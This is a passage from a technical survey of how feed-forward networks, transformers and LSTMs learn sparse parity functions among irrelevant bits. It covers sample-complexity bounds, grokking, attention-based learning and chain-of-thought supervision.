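The gap shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2), so the number of examples needed to detect it grows roughly as n^(k−1). Relief's scores shrink at the same rate.

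The table omits the case of three relevant bits because both of this neuron's gradients are 0 when k is odd. This happens because having more +1s than −1s is uncorrelated with the parity of any even number of bits. Adding a suitable constant to the neuron's total breaks the symmetry that makes the gradients 0.

For even k, Barak and colleagues prove that a ReLU network can learn the parity from this signal. The number of hidden neurons depends on k and the desired accuracy but not on n. With a batch of about n^k examples, the first step makes the weights of the relevant bits distinguishable from the others. Their procedure then freezes those weights and trains only the output layer. The proof requires initial weights of +1 or −1, but exact calculations on 15-bit strings gave gaps of similar size for other common random initial weights.

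### Progress while accuracy stays flat

With smaller batches, the network needs many steps to accumulate the same evidence, and its accuracy barely changes during those steps. Barak and colleagues analyse this process in a simplified network that divides the string into k blocks, each with exactly one relevant bit, then computes a weighted sum of the bits in each block and multiplies the sums.

If the gradient is exact, only the relevant weights in this network change, and each grows at a rate equal to the product of the others. With three relevant bits and all weights starting at 1, the relevant weights share a value v that grows at the rate v², so v doubles by time 1/2 and goes to infinity at time 1. The other bits in each block still contribute a random total, typically about 10 for a block of 100 bits. Until v is comparable to that total, the network predicts little better than chance.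 The following values are for 300 bits in three blocks.

| Share of training time | Relevant weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 50.2% |
| 75% | 4 | 51.5% |
| 90% | 10 | 66% |
| 95% | 20 | 94% |

The relevant weights grow throughout training, but nearly all the improvement in accuracy comes in the last quarter. Barak and colleagues prove that, for three or more relevant bits, the share of time spent below 51% accuracy approaches 100% as the blocks get longer.

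Ordinary networks follow a similar pattern. Barak and colleagues found that the farthest any weight had moved from its starting value rose steadily during the flat period. In tests with a neuron that used a sine function, the Fourier gap also grew during training, which their theory does not explain.

These measurements are evidence that the network doesn't find the parity by trying weights at random. A random search would be more likely to succeed on its first attempt than on any later one, yet none of a million training runs finished much earlier than the typical run. Training time also depended mainly on the starting weights, and runs with the same starting weights but different random examples took similar times.

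### How many steps the networks took

Barak and colleagues tested 15 network configurations on strings of up to 30 bits, including ReLU networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden neurons. They trained each with batches of 1 to 1,024 new examples. For every combination, they trained 25 networks at each of four learning rates (step sizes). A configuration passed if at least 20% of the networks at one of those rates reached 100% accuracy on 8,192 test strings.

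All 15 configurations passed within 100,000 steps. With a batch size of 1, this is at most 100,000 examples, far fewer than the billion possible 30-bit strings. ReLU networks with only k hidden neurons also learned the task, but needed batches of at least 16. The criterion is lenient, since a configuration could pass even if four out of five runs failed, but Barak and colleagues report that training was very reliable for the 15 configurations when batches were large enough.

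On short strings, the number of steps grew as a power of n, and the power increased with k, as the statistical-query argument suggests. The growth was steeper on longer strings. Barak and colleagues suspect that the original signal weakens because the weights drift before the network has seen enough examples to identify the relevant bits. The results on short strings therefore can't safely be extended to hundreds of bits.

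The networks also tolerated randomly flipped labels. Gradient descent is much slower than Gaussian elimination on clean data, but it averages over many examples, which limits the effect of a few wrong labels.

### Reaching the lower bound with sign gradient descent

Barak and colleagues' proof uses about n^(k+1) examples in total. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reduces this to about n^(k−1), ignoring logarithmic factors. With four relevant bits, doubling the length of the string multiplies the first number by 32 and the second by eight.

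Their network applies the function z^k to each neuron's total instead of the ReLU. They first show that 2^k such neurons can represent the parity, with one neuron for each pattern of signs on the relevant bits. For two bits,

(x₁ + x₂)² + (−x₁ − x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)² − (−x₁ + x₂)² = 8x₁x₂.

Training has to find weights close to these. Every weight starts at +1 or −1, and each neuron has a fixed output weight of +1 or −1.

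1. The exact gradient for an irrelevant bit is 0. The derivative of z^k contains products of at most k − 1 bits, so it is uncorrelated with the parity of k + 1 bits that an irrelevant bit produces.
2. The gradient for a relevant bit has size k! at the start, whatever the length of the string.
3. Sign gradient descent ignores gradients below a threshold and moves every other weight by the same amount, up or down. This stops a few neurons with very large gradients from dominating.
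4. Weight decay shrinks all the weights a little at every step. The irrelevant weights fade because nothing opposes the decay. In about half the neurons, the gradient restores the relevant weights as fast as they decay, and these neurons come to resemble the ones in the formula.

The irrelevant weights shrink by a constant factor per step, so only about k log n steps are needed. The batches must be large because the irrelevant bits still add noise to the measured gradient. With three relevant bits, this noise is as large as the signal in a batch of about 1,200 examples for 40 input bits and 4,800 for 80. Reliable training needs more examples, but the number grows at the same rate.

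The width is exponential in k but does not depend on n. For fixed k, multiplying the number of weights by the number of examples gives about n^k averages, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. With three relevant bits, doubling the string length requires four times as many examples and twice as many weights, so the work increases eightfold. The number of candidate subsets also rises about eightfold.

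This result applies to a network designed for the problem, since the experimenter must know k to choose the function z^k. Kou and colleagues credit Glasgow (2023) with a similar result for two relevant bits and an ordinary ReLU network, which also needs a number of examples roughly proportional to n.

### Trading data, width, time and luck

Edelman and colleagues' condition constrains only the product of the numbers of weights, steps and examples, relative to the chance of success, so in principle a learner with few examples could compensate with a wider network, longer training or many attempts. They show that networks can achieve part of this tradeoff when each hidden neuron starts with weights of 1 on s randomly chosen bits and 0 on the rest.

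A neuron needs fewer examples to learn if its s starting bits include all the relevant ones, because the other n − s bits add no noise to its first gradient. With n = 100 bits, k = 4 of them relevant, and s = 11, about one neuron in 12,000 meets this condition. Such a neuron can detect the relevant bits with roughly s^(k−1) examples instead of n^(k−1), about 750 times fewer. A wide enough network will almost certainly contain such neurons.

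For even k and s well above k, Edelman and colleagues prove that a width of about (n/s)^k and a number of examples proportional to (s/k)^(k−1) · n² log n are enough. If s is a fixed fraction of n, the width does not depend on n, but the number of examples grows as n^(k+1) log n. If s stays constant as n grows, the number of examples grows only as n² log n, but the width grows as n^k. They add that limiting the size of the gradients would remove the n² factor.

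They then tested ordinary training in about 200,000 runs, mostly on 100-bit strings with three or four relevant bits. The networks had 10 to 100,000 hidden neurons, and the fixed training sets had 100 to a million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often, needed fewer examples and converged in fewer steps. Networks could learn the parity of k relevant bits out of n from far fewer than n^k examples, which is a million when n is 100 and k is 3. Starting each neuron with only two non-zero weights helped further.

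Barak and colleagues found that extra width soon stopped reducing training time on a parity of three bits among 40. Their networks received new examples at every step, so a neuron with unfavorable initial weights could still learn from later examples. With a fixed training set, more training provides no new examples, but a wider network is more likely to contain neurons that can learn from the existing ones.

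In Edelman and colleagues' experiments, networks of some widths succeeded less often or trained more slowly as the training set grew, but wider networks did not. When the training set was barely large enough for learning to succeed, networks needed many more training steps.

### Memorising first and generalising later

Those slow runs often show grokking, in which a network fits all its training examples long before it can label new ones. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues studied this in *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) on several tasks, including a parity of three bits among 40. Their feed-forward network had 1,000 hidden neurons and was trained on 1,200 examples. Testing every triple of bits would identify the relevant three from about 20 examples, but the network has 40,000 weights in its first layer alone and can memorise the labels instead.

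They divided the network into its hidden layer, which represents each string, and its readout, the output weights that turn this representation into a label. To measure the representation's quality, they projected it onto random directions and found how many were needed to keep the two classes separable by a weighted sum. A smaller number means the representation separates the classes more robustly.

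Across their tasks and networks, this number began falling well before accuracy on test examples rose. By the time accuracy rose, the number had completed between about 20% and 80% of its total fall on training examples and between 5% and 50% on test examples. Meanwhile, updates to the readout favoured the training examples, usually most strongly after the network had fitted the training set and before it generalised. Chou and colleagues conclude that representations improve gradually and that the readout memorises the training examples before the representations are good enough to generalise.

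This supports Barak and colleagues' account of hidden progress with a measure that does not require knowing that the task is a parity. But the percentages are ranges over parity and two other tasks, so they do not show how much of the improvement on parity came early. The comparison with networks that did not grok is also hard to interpret. For the feed-forward parity network, Chou and colleagues raised the number of examples to 5,000, reduced the initial output weights tenfold and increased the learning rate tenfold. Any of these changes could have affected how soon the network generalised.

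### Irrelevant variables and poor local optima

A network can also get stuck before it fits even the training examples. Guo and Barbu (2020), in *A study of local optima for learning feature interactions using neural networks*, measured how irrelevant variables affect this risk. Their inputs were random numbers between −1 and 1, and the label depended on whether the product of the first k was positive, so the sign of each number acts as a bit. The task is somewhat harder than ordinary parity because a number close to zero barely changes a neuron's total but can still reverse the label.

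They trained ReLU networks from many random starting points and found local optima of very different quality. A local optimum is a set of weights that no small change can improve. To measure how hard the good optima were to reach, they counted how many random starts a network needed, on average, to achieve a training AUC of at least 0.95. AUC is the probability that the network gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one.

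Guo and Barbu found that, with 20 hidden neurons and 3,000 examples, the number of random starts needed to train a network successfully grew faster than exponentially as they added irrelevant variables. They concluded that training such networks on products of three, four or five variables is impractical with hundreds of irrelevant ones. Barak and colleagues saw much slower growth on short strings, but their networks received new examples at every step. With a fixed training set, each irrelevant variable weakens the signal, so success increasingly depends on starting with favorable weights by chance.

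Even with only 15 variables in total, the networks never matched the test accuracy of networks that received only the relevant ones. Adding hidden neurons made the training data easier to fit but soon stopped improving results on new data. Edelman and colleagues found that greater width consistently helped, but the two studies used different inputs and training methods, and neither tested which difference explained the contrasting results.

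Removing variables during training worked better. Guo and Barbu started with 1,024 hidden neurons and gradually deleted those with the least influence on the output until 128 remained. They then deleted the input variables with the smallest weights until only k remained. On data with 15 variables, the resulting network usually did better on new examples than one trained on only the relevant variables. Like backward elimination, the method removes variables while the relevant ones are still present together, but it ranks them by weight instead of retraining a classifier without each one. The experimenter must also choose how many variables to keep.

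### Adding irrelevant bits after training

A curriculum can avoid much of the search by starting with short strings and adding irrelevant bits later. Sutro Group's *Sparse Parity* (2026) reports a test of this with three relevant bits. The network first learned the parity on ten-bit strings. The experimenters then added inputs for 40 more irrelevant bits and continued training.

The process took 20 epochs, or passes through the training set, compared with 292 for a network trained on 50 bits from the start. Accuracy exceeded 95% within one epoch of adding the new bits. Once the network had large weights on the relevant bits, the 40 irrelevant ones had little effect. This result supports the view that irrelevant bits hinder learning mainly before a network has identified the relevant ones.

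The saving depends on having all three relevant bits among the first ten, which reduces the number of candidate subsets from 19,600 to 120. An experimenter who picked ten of the 50 bits at random would include all three relevant ones only about once in 163 attempts. A curriculum therefore helps when the experimenter already has a good idea of which bits might matter. Otherwise, the experimenter has to search for the right ten bits instead.

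The comparison also depends on the training settings. In an earlier experiment by the Sutro Group, a network trained directly on 50 bits stayed at 54% accuracy. Even 20-bit parity had seemed unlearnable until the group lowered the learning rate from 0.5 to 0.1, increased the batch size from 1 to 32 and used 500 training examples instead of 200. Accuracy then reached 99%. In a sweep of weight decay on 20-bit strings, only values between 0.01 and 0.05 worked. A network's failure on sparse parity may therefore be due as much to unsuitable settings as to the number of irrelevant bits.

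## Transformers that attend over input positions

A transformer can treat each bit of a string as a separate token, the basic unit of its input, and use attention to weight the positions. These weights apply to the bits of a single input, whereas the attention classifiers described earlier weight labelled examples. If the same positions are relevant throughout training, an attention head could learn to give the irrelevant ones almost no weight.

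Each head scores every position and takes a softmax-weighted average of the tokens. In the five-bit task, where bits 3 and 5 are relevant, one head could put its weight on position 3 and another on position 5. The average of their outputs is 0, ½ or 1, depending on how many of the two bits are 1. A small feed-forward network can map these to the labels 0, 1 and 0. A head with equal weights on all five positions would pass on only the share of ones in the whole string, which is little help in computing the label.

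*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) points out that softmax weights reach zero only in the limit of an infinite gap between scores. In practice, a modest gap is enough. With 100 bits, a head puts 99% of its weight on one position if that position's score exceeds all the others by 9.2. With 1,000 bits, the gap has to be 11.5. Irrelevant bits therefore interfere little once a head has learned which position to attend to.

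### A model with few parameters

Han and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Attention Learning is Needed to Efficiently Learn Parity Function*, prove that a transformer with one layer and k heads can learn a parity of k bits. The number of parameters is proportional to k, however long the string is.

1. Each position has a fixed place on a circle, so neighbouring positions are 360/n degrees apart.
2. Each head has an arrow, which two trainable numbers describe. A position's score is higher the more closely its place on the circle lines up with the arrow. The arrows start in random directions.
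3. The model averages the outputs of the heads. If the k arrows point at the k relevant positions, k times this average is the number of ones among the relevant bits.
4. A fixed feed-forward network converts that number into +1 if it is even and −1 if it is odd.

Training changes only the arrows. The part that computes the parity is fixed in advance, so the experimenter must know k, the number of relevant bits. Including the fixed parts, the model has 18k + 2 parameters, or 56 when k = 3.

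A feed-forward network with no connections to the irrelevant bits can represent the same parity with only 2k + 2 distinct parameters. But a network that has to find the relevant bits must start with a connection to every bit, because gradient descent can't add missing connections and a network that lacks a connection to even one relevant bit does no better than chance. It therefore needs at least n parameters. The best guarantee that Han and Ghoshdastidar cite for one hidden layer, from Daniely and Malach (2020), uses a number of parameters proportional to nk⁷ log k. An attention head doesn't need a separate parameter for each bit, because changing the direction of its vector can move its attention weight to any position.

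The saving depends on the circle being fixed, because a transformer that learns a separate embedding for each position also needs a number of parameters proportional to n. A drawback of the circle is that neighbouring positions get closer together as n grows. The proof assumes a softmax temperature τ of order 1/n, where the softmax divides scores by τ, so a smaller τ sharpens the weights. With 100 bits, τ = 1/100 and an arrow of length 1, a head that points straight at one position gives it only about 25% of the weight, and most of the rest goes to its neighbours. To reach 99%, the ratio of the arrow's length to τ must be about 2,700 instead of 100, and this ratio must quadruple each time n doubles.

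### Why few parameters need not mean fast training

The proof assumes that every gradient is an exact average over all 2^n strings, so it doesn't establish how many examples training needs. It shows that each training step reduces the loss by at least a fixed fraction, but as n grows, this fraction shrinks in proportion to 1/2^n or faster. Each added bit, relevant or not, therefore at least doubles the number of training steps the proof requires.

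Training may be slow, for the same reason as with other gradient methods. If no head gives noticeable weight to one of the relevant bits, the model can't predict the label from the others, so the gradient pushes the output towards 0 and contains almost no information about where the missing bit is.

Having fewer parameters can be a disadvantage here. Edelman and colleagues' statistical-query condition sets a minimum for the product of the number of parameters, training steps and examples. With four relevant bits among 100, Han and Ghoshdastidar's transformer trains eight parameters, while a feed-forward network with four hidden neurons trains at least 400. The minimum for steps times examples is therefore at least 50 times higher for the transformer.

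### What happens if attention is frozen

Han and Ghoshdastidar also consider the opposite case, where the heads are fixed and only the feed-forward network learns. For any choice of m fixed heads (m here counts heads, not irrelevant bits), the expected loss stays close to 1, the loss from always answering 0, for some set of relevant bits. This holds unless m² times the size of the network's weights grows at least in proportion to n.

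1. Each head ranks the positions by score. If there are far fewer heads than positions, at least one position is outside the top 1/m of every head's ranking.
2. On almost every string, many positions score at least as high as that one, so no head gives it more than about 5m/n of its weight. With four heads and 1,000 bits, that is 2%.
3. Flipping the bit at that position barely changes the heads' outputs, but it reverses the label if the bit is relevant.
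4. The feed-forward network can produce both labels only by magnifying a tiny difference, which takes large weights.

This bound is weak at ordinary lengths. For k = 4, the fixed network in the first result already has very large weights. If the frozen model could use weights of that size, the bound would exclude nothing until n exceeded about 23,000. A stronger result holds if each frozen head picks a single position instead of averaging. No classifier can then succeed unless the number of heads grows in proportion to n.

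The "needed" in the paper's title applies only to this kind of model. Its feed-forward part receives a few averages instead of the individual bits, so the attention heads have to select the relevant bits. An ordinary feed-forward network receives every bit and can learn a sparse parity without attention.

### Representing a parity and finding it

A network may be able to compute a parity with the right weights even if training never finds those weights. Sensitivity helps to separate what a network can compute from what training can find. The sensitivity of a function at a string is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. Average sensitivity is the mean over all strings, and it equals total influence, the quantity mentioned earlier for majority.

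| Function | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Constant | 0 |
| AND of two bits | 1 |
| Majority of n bits | about 0.8√n |
| Parity of k bits among n | k |
| Parity of all n bits | n |

*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) uses average sensitivity to prove that no one-layer transformer of fixed size can compute the parity of all n bits at every length. Each head in the layer outputs a ratio of weighted sums of the bits, so the final answer depends on a fixed number of such sums. The average sensitivity of any such function grows no faster than √n, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the average sensitivity of full parity is n.

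Two-layer transformers can compute parity, but the known constructions rely on unusual features, such as position codes that depend on the length of the string. Kozachinskiy and colleagues give a four-layer construction without these features.

Their limit does not prevent a one-layer transformer from computing a sparse parity, because the parity's sensitivity stays at k however many irrelevant bits there are. Han and Ghoshdastidar's model represents it with one layer and k heads. When the hidden subset is small, the difficulty is therefore finding the relevant bits.

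### Transformers and LSTMs with wrong labels

Before transformers, the leading networks for sequences were LSTMs, which read their input one item at a time and keep a running summary. LSTMs did better than transformers on several artificial languages, including the parity of a whole string. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, found that transformers did better than LSTMs when some of the input bits were irrelevant.

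LSTMs and transformers were trained on 30,000 strings of 40 bits. When all 40 bits were relevant, LSTMs learned the parity easily and transformers had difficulty. When only four were relevant, transformers generalised well, while LSTMs fitted every training label but stayed near chance on new strings. An LSTM can compute full parity by storing one bit that records whether the number of 1s so far is odd, but for sparse parity it must also track its position in the string.

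Both kinds of network could learn a parity of four bits from 20-bit inputs. The LSTMs failed when the number of irrelevant bits rose from 16 to 36 and k stayed at 4, although the number of possible subsets grew only 19-fold, from 4,845 to 91,390.

The transformers also reached perfect accuracy on clean test strings when 5% to 20% of the training labels were flipped. Their training accuracy levelled off at the share of correct labels, so they had learned the parity without memorising the errors. Some began to memorise the errors when training continued much longer.

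With correct labels, transformers sometimes learned the parity from only 2,500 examples in fewer than 10,000 steps. With 1,000 examples, every run overfitted, although testing all the subsets would identify the right one from about 24 examples. Bhattamishra and colleagues could not get transformers to generalise well on longer strings, with five relevant bits among 100 (75 million possible subsets). Both k and the number of irrelevant bits were larger in that test, so the test does not show which increase mattered more.

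### Whether a preference for low sensitivity explains this

Bhattamishra and colleagues had expected transformers and LSTMs to differ because of how they behave on other functions. Transformers with random weights were more likely than LSTMs to compute functions of low sensitivity. When both were trained on random labels for 1,000 strings, their sensitivity rose, but the transformers ended with lower values. Sparse parity has low sensitivity for its input length, so a preference for such functions could lead a network to learn the parity rather than memorise the training labels. On 40-bit strings, the hidden parity has an average sensitivity of 4, compared with about 20 for a function that fits the training labels but is otherwise random.

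That reasoning does not explain how training finds the right bits. All 91,390 parities of four bits have the same sensitivity, so a preference for low sensitivity does not favour the correct one over the rest. Bhattamishra and colleagues write that the bias is "not a direct explanation" of their results on sparse functions. They expected transformers to find the bits by something like the hidden progress that Barak and colleagues described in feed-forward networks, and they left open why LSTMs overfit. The two architectures performed about equally on a version of the task with strings of varying length.

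### Noise in the input bits

Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by Simplicity*, put errors in the inputs instead of the labels. They computed each label from a clean string, then flipped each bit of the string with probability p before training. They tested on clean strings, so a network had to recover the original rule from corrupted examples.

For parity, this amounts to adding label noise. Flipping an irrelevant bit has no effect, since the bit was random anyway, but flipping an odd number of relevant bits makes the label wrong for the string the network receives. With p = 5%, this happens in about 17% of examples when there are four relevant bits and about 28% when there are eight. The rate of wrong labels depends on k and not on the number of irrelevant bits, though a learner still has to find the relevant bits from the noisier labels.

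Peters and colleagues trained 300 transformers and 300 LSTMs at each noise level, with random starting weights and settings, on 20-bit strings in which four bits were relevant. A run counted as a success if it reached 95% accuracy on clean strings. Many runs of both kinds failed. The two architectures succeeded about equally often without noise, but transformers succeeded more often when noise was present.

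Parity is an unusually favourable case because the best way to predict the label from a corrupted string is to compute the same parity on that string. A network that does as well as possible on noisy data has therefore also learned the clean rule. The same is true of the majority of an odd number of bits, but not of most rules.

One rule that Peters and colleagues tested shows how the best predictor for noisy data can differ from the true rule. The label is 1 if at least two of four relevant bits are 1, and each bit is flipped with probability 32%. Given the corrupted string, 0 is the more likely label only if all four relevant bits appear as 0, so the best predictor outputs 1 for the other 15 of the 16 patterns. On clean data it is wrong for the four patterns with exactly one 1, so its accuracy is 75%. Its average sensitivity is 0.5, compared with 1.5 for the true rule. Transformers usually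 failed to learn the true rule and had almost no advantage over LSTMs.

With 3,200 random rules on five to eight relevant bits, the transformers also came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy data but failed on clean strings. They did worse when the best noisy predictor had much lower sensitivity than the true rule. In those cases, the predictor usually also had a larger accuracy advantage over the true rule on noisy data, which could explain the failures even if transformers have no preference for simple functions.

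To separate the two explanations, Peters and colleagues constructed a rule for which the best predictor from noisy bits was far less sensitive than the rule itself but barely more accurate. Transformers still learned the less sensitive predictor. They could learn the true rule when the training loss also rewarded high sensitivity, but only if that reward was about the right strength. This supports the idea that transformers' preference for less sensitive functions is part of why they fail to learn the true rule. It also means that a transformer's success on sparse parity with noisy bits is poor evidence that it would recover other rules from similar data.

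### When relevant and irrelevant bits grow together

In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) compared a small GPT-style transformer with a three-layer feed-forward network. Half the bits in each string were relevant (eight in a 16-bit string, for example), so longer strings had more relevant bits as well as more irrelevant ones. Most of the experiments therefore cannot isolate the effect of the irrelevant bits.

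With 8,000 training examples and 10,000 steps, both networks reliably learned the parity on strings of up to 16 bits. The training set contained at most an eighth of the 65,536 possible 16-bit strings. With ten times as many examples, the feed-forward network learned the parity on strings of up to 22 bits, but the transformer did worse. When the transformer was trained on new examples at every step, it failed on strings of more than ten bits.

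The next table gives the transformer's average accuracy on 18-bit strings. In the last two columns, the number of steps grows with the training set, so that each example appears about 320 times.

| Training examples | Training accuracy, 10,000 steps | Test accuracy, 10,000 steps | Training accuracy, scaled steps | Test accuracy, scaled steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
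| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 240,000 | not reported | not reported | 100% | 100% |

With 2,400 examples, the transformer memorised the training set. With 80,000 examples, it could not fit even the training labels in 10,000 steps, but it learned the parity perfectly in 100,000 steps. More varied data therefore slowed training without lowering the accuracy the transformer could eventually reach.

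The row for 8,000 examples gives an idea of the chance variation. Scaling the number of steps also gives 10,000 steps in that row, so its two test accuracies, 75.7% and 70.5%, come from the same number of examples and steps. Each figure is an average over at least five runs. These averages probably combine runs that found the parity with runs that did not, since a partly correct subset does no better than chance.

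Paren reports that larger training sets slowed the transformer's learning even when the number of steps grew with them. On 22-bit strings, training accuracy was 90.4% with 24,000 examples and 77.1% with 240,000. But test accuracy rose from 59.7% to 70.2% with the larger set, so the smaller set's higher training accuracy was largely due to memorisation. The results at a fixed 10,000 steps are better evidence of a slowdown, because test accuracy also fell with larger training sets.

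Paren suggests that more varied data lower the signal-to-noise ratio of each gradient, but does not test this. A practical remedy was to train on a tenth of the examples for the first 90% of the steps and then on the full set.

### Comparing the two architectures

The feed-forward network needed fewer parameters and less computation than the transformer to learn these parities. The smallest feed-forward network had about 2,000 parameters and learned parities on strings of up to 18 bits from fresh examples. The smallest transformer had about 40,000 parameters and had trouble learning them on eight bits. Paren notes that this differs from what one might expect from Han and Ghoshdastidar's theory.

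However, the two results are compatible. Han and Ghoshdastidar's advantage is that the number of parameters grows with k instead of n, and this advantage disappears when k is always half of n. Their transformer also has a built-in parity function and exact gradients, whereas Paren's had to learn everything from samples.

With noisy labels, Paren's transformer was less likely to overfit than the feed-forward network, as in the earlier comparisons with LSTMs. The architecture may not be the only reason. The transformer had about 35 times as many parameters at the standard size, and it was trained with weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to limit overfitting. The feed-forward network was trained without either.

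One experiment varied the number of irrelevant bits alone. Its strings contained an eight-bit section with four relevant bits, whose parity matched the label 85% of the time, and a second section of 6 to 12 bits. In some runs the second section was pure noise, so lengthening it raised the total from 14 to 20 bits while the number of relevant bits stayed at four. The added bits made little difference except when training examples were scarce.

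Over this narrow range, the number of possible four-bit subsets rises about fivefold, from 1,001 to 4,845. If half the bits had been relevant, the same increase in length would have raised the number 54-fold. The result suggests that the growth of k caused much of the difficulty in the main experiments, but six more irrelevant bits are too few to predict the effect of hundreds.

Distractors did more harm when they were partly predictive. In another experiment, five short sections each matched the label 60% of the time, and a sixth always matched it. With 8,000 examples, both networks fitted almost all the training labels. But they had trouble using the sixth section once it was ten bits long, unless the other five had only two bits each.

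### Teaching the intermediate parities

In all these experiments, the network learned only from final labels. If a model instead writes out intermediate steps before its answer, called a chain of thought, training can supervise those steps too. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, use this supervision to divide one large search into many small ones.

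They pair the relevant bits, take the parity of each pair, and repeat with the results until one value is left. This turns a parity of k bits into k − 1 parities of two. With four relevant bits among 100, there are 3.9 million possible subsets but only 4,950 pairs of input bits. The first two parities each require a search among those pairs, and the last requires a search among about 5,000 pairs, because the two earlier results are added to the input bits.

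The one-layer transformer generates the intermediate parities as additional tokens. For each new token, it has a separate attention weight for every earlier position. A fixed function then converts the average of two ±1 values into their product, which is possible because the average is 0 if the values differ and +1 or −1 if they agree.

Attention starts out uniform. For each pair of earlier positions, the gradient for a new token then contains the average, over the training examples, of the token's correct value times the values at those two positions. This product is always 1 for the pair the token should use, while for other pairs it usually averages close to 0. The two positions in the right pair therefore receive a larger gradient than the rest.

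Kim and Suzuki prove that slightly more than n² examples and a single large gradient step are enough to learn the parity if training uses teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier answers at each stage. The exponent stays at about 2 however large k is, whereas the best gradient method described earlier needs about n^(k−1) examples when it has only the final labels.

Without teacher forcing, early mistakes spoil later steps. Kim and Suzuki therefore add a filter that blanks out a step while earlier answers are still uninformative. The transformer then learns one level of the tree per update, so it needs log₂ k updates in total.

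### Adding one relevant bit at a time

In *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the running parity, as in the in-context experiments with intermediate answers, instead of a tree. For example, if bits 2, 3, 5 and 8 are relevant and the string is 01001101, the relevant bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1.

| Format | Intermediate answers | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
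| Label only | none | 1 |
| Tree of pairs | 1 (bits 2 and 3), 0 (bits 5 and 8) | 1 |
| Running parity | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |

Each answer in the running parity adds one relevant bit, so the transformer again has to find only one position at a time. Wen and colleagues prove that a number of examples roughly proportional to n is then enough when k is somewhat smaller than n.

In the proof, the feed-forward weights first become correlated with the relevant bit for each step. This correlation increases the attention on that bit until the bit receives almost all of it. The feed-forward layer then learns to combine the bit with the previous answer.

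Wen and colleagues show that a one-layer transformer can represent the parity without writing any steps. But if training has limited memory and makes only a fixed number of passes over the data, the same model needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with k to learn the parity from final labels. It cannot retain enough information about past examples to work out which bits are relevant. The theorem does not cover repeated passes beyond that fixed number, and these did help in their experiments.

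They also trained ordinary GPT-2-style transformers on 30-bit strings with one to four relevant bits. The number of examples needed grew exponentially with the number of relevant bits when the training data did not include steps, and linearly when it did. With three relevant bits, accuracy rose sharply when attention became concentrated on a few positions, whether or not the training data included steps. This timing is consistent with transformers learning sparse parity by narrowing their attention, but it does not prove that the narrowing caused the improvement.

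Intermediate steps are useful even when there are no irrelevant bits. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much better learning guarantee for the parity of all the bits when the training data include these steps. For sparse parity, however, writing the steps requires knowing which bits are relevant.

### Rewards for steps, and steps that disappear

Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently*, ask whether a transformer can learn the steps from rewards. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Rewarding only the final answer gives almost no information about which bits are relevant, for the same reason that training on final labels gives almost none.

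A reward for every step works much better. Lyu and colleagues judge each step by whether it follows correctly from the model's own previous step, even if that one was wrong. Every step then gets useful feedback from the beginning, and the transformer can learn the whole chain in one update. If training compares each self-generated step with a fixed correct answer, later steps get useful feedback only once the earlier ones are right, so the transformer learns one step per update.

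In their main analysis, a mask limits each step to the results of the previous one. The irrelevant input bits can therefore receive attention only in the first step, which makes the later searches easier than in an unrestricted transformer. Lyu and colleagues prove the same two patterns of learning for AND and OR, so the difference comes from the feedback and is not specific to parity.

A transformer can also learn from written steps and later answer without them. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) trains a (log₂ k)-layer model in stages, using slightly more than n² examples in each. Eight relevant bits require three layers, one for each level of the tree. After the last stage, the model computes the parity in a single pass. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) analyses a one-layer transformer without a softmax, trained with a similar curriculum that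 gradually removes the written steps until the model gives the answer directly.

The finished models take a string and return only its label, as a model trained on labels alone would. Gradient descent can therefore reach weights that compute a large hidden parity directly if the training data first include the intermediate parities.

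## How far results on parity carry over to other data

Failure on parity with irrelevant bits does not by itself show that a method cannot ignore irrelevant features, or that it will do badly on real data that contain many of them. Those conclusions assume that the irrelevant bits caused the failure, that relevant features are as hard to detect in other data as in parity, and that a good classifier ignores every feature it doesn't need.

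An experimenter can test whether irrelevant bits cause a classifier's failure on parity by removing those bits or changing the rule. Prototype classifiers fail on XOR even without irrelevant bits, and C4.5, the greedy tree builder, copes with irrelevant bits when the rule is a conjunction. Irrelevant bits alone therefore do not explain either method's failure on parity. Nearest neighbour's failure is easier to attribute to irrelevant bits, because they harm it under many different rules.

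### Biased bits

The second assumption fails if the bits are biased. Suppose every bit in the string is +1 with probability 0.75, and the label is the product of the two relevant bits.

| Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 9/16 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 3/16 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 3/16 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1/16 | +1 |

The label is +1 in 75% of cases when bit 1 is +1 and in 25% when bit 1 is −1. It is +1 in 62.5% of cases whichever value an irrelevant bit takes.

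A learner can find the relevant bits by checking each bit separately. In 300 examples, a relevant bit matches the label about 225 times and an irrelevant one about 169 times. Among 98 irrelevant bits, the one that matches most often typically reaches about 190 matches by chance. Among 10,000, it would reach only about 202, so adding irrelevant bits makes the relevant ones very little harder to find.

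Some methods that fail on fair bits do well on these data. The relevant bits average 0.8 in class +1 and 0 in class −1, while the irrelevant bits average 0.5 in both. Given enough examples, a prototype classifier would be right on about 94% of inputs, compared with 50% for fair bits. It still would not have learned parity, because it would predict +1 only when both relevant bits are +1. It would be wrong whenever both are −1, which happens on only 1 input in 16.

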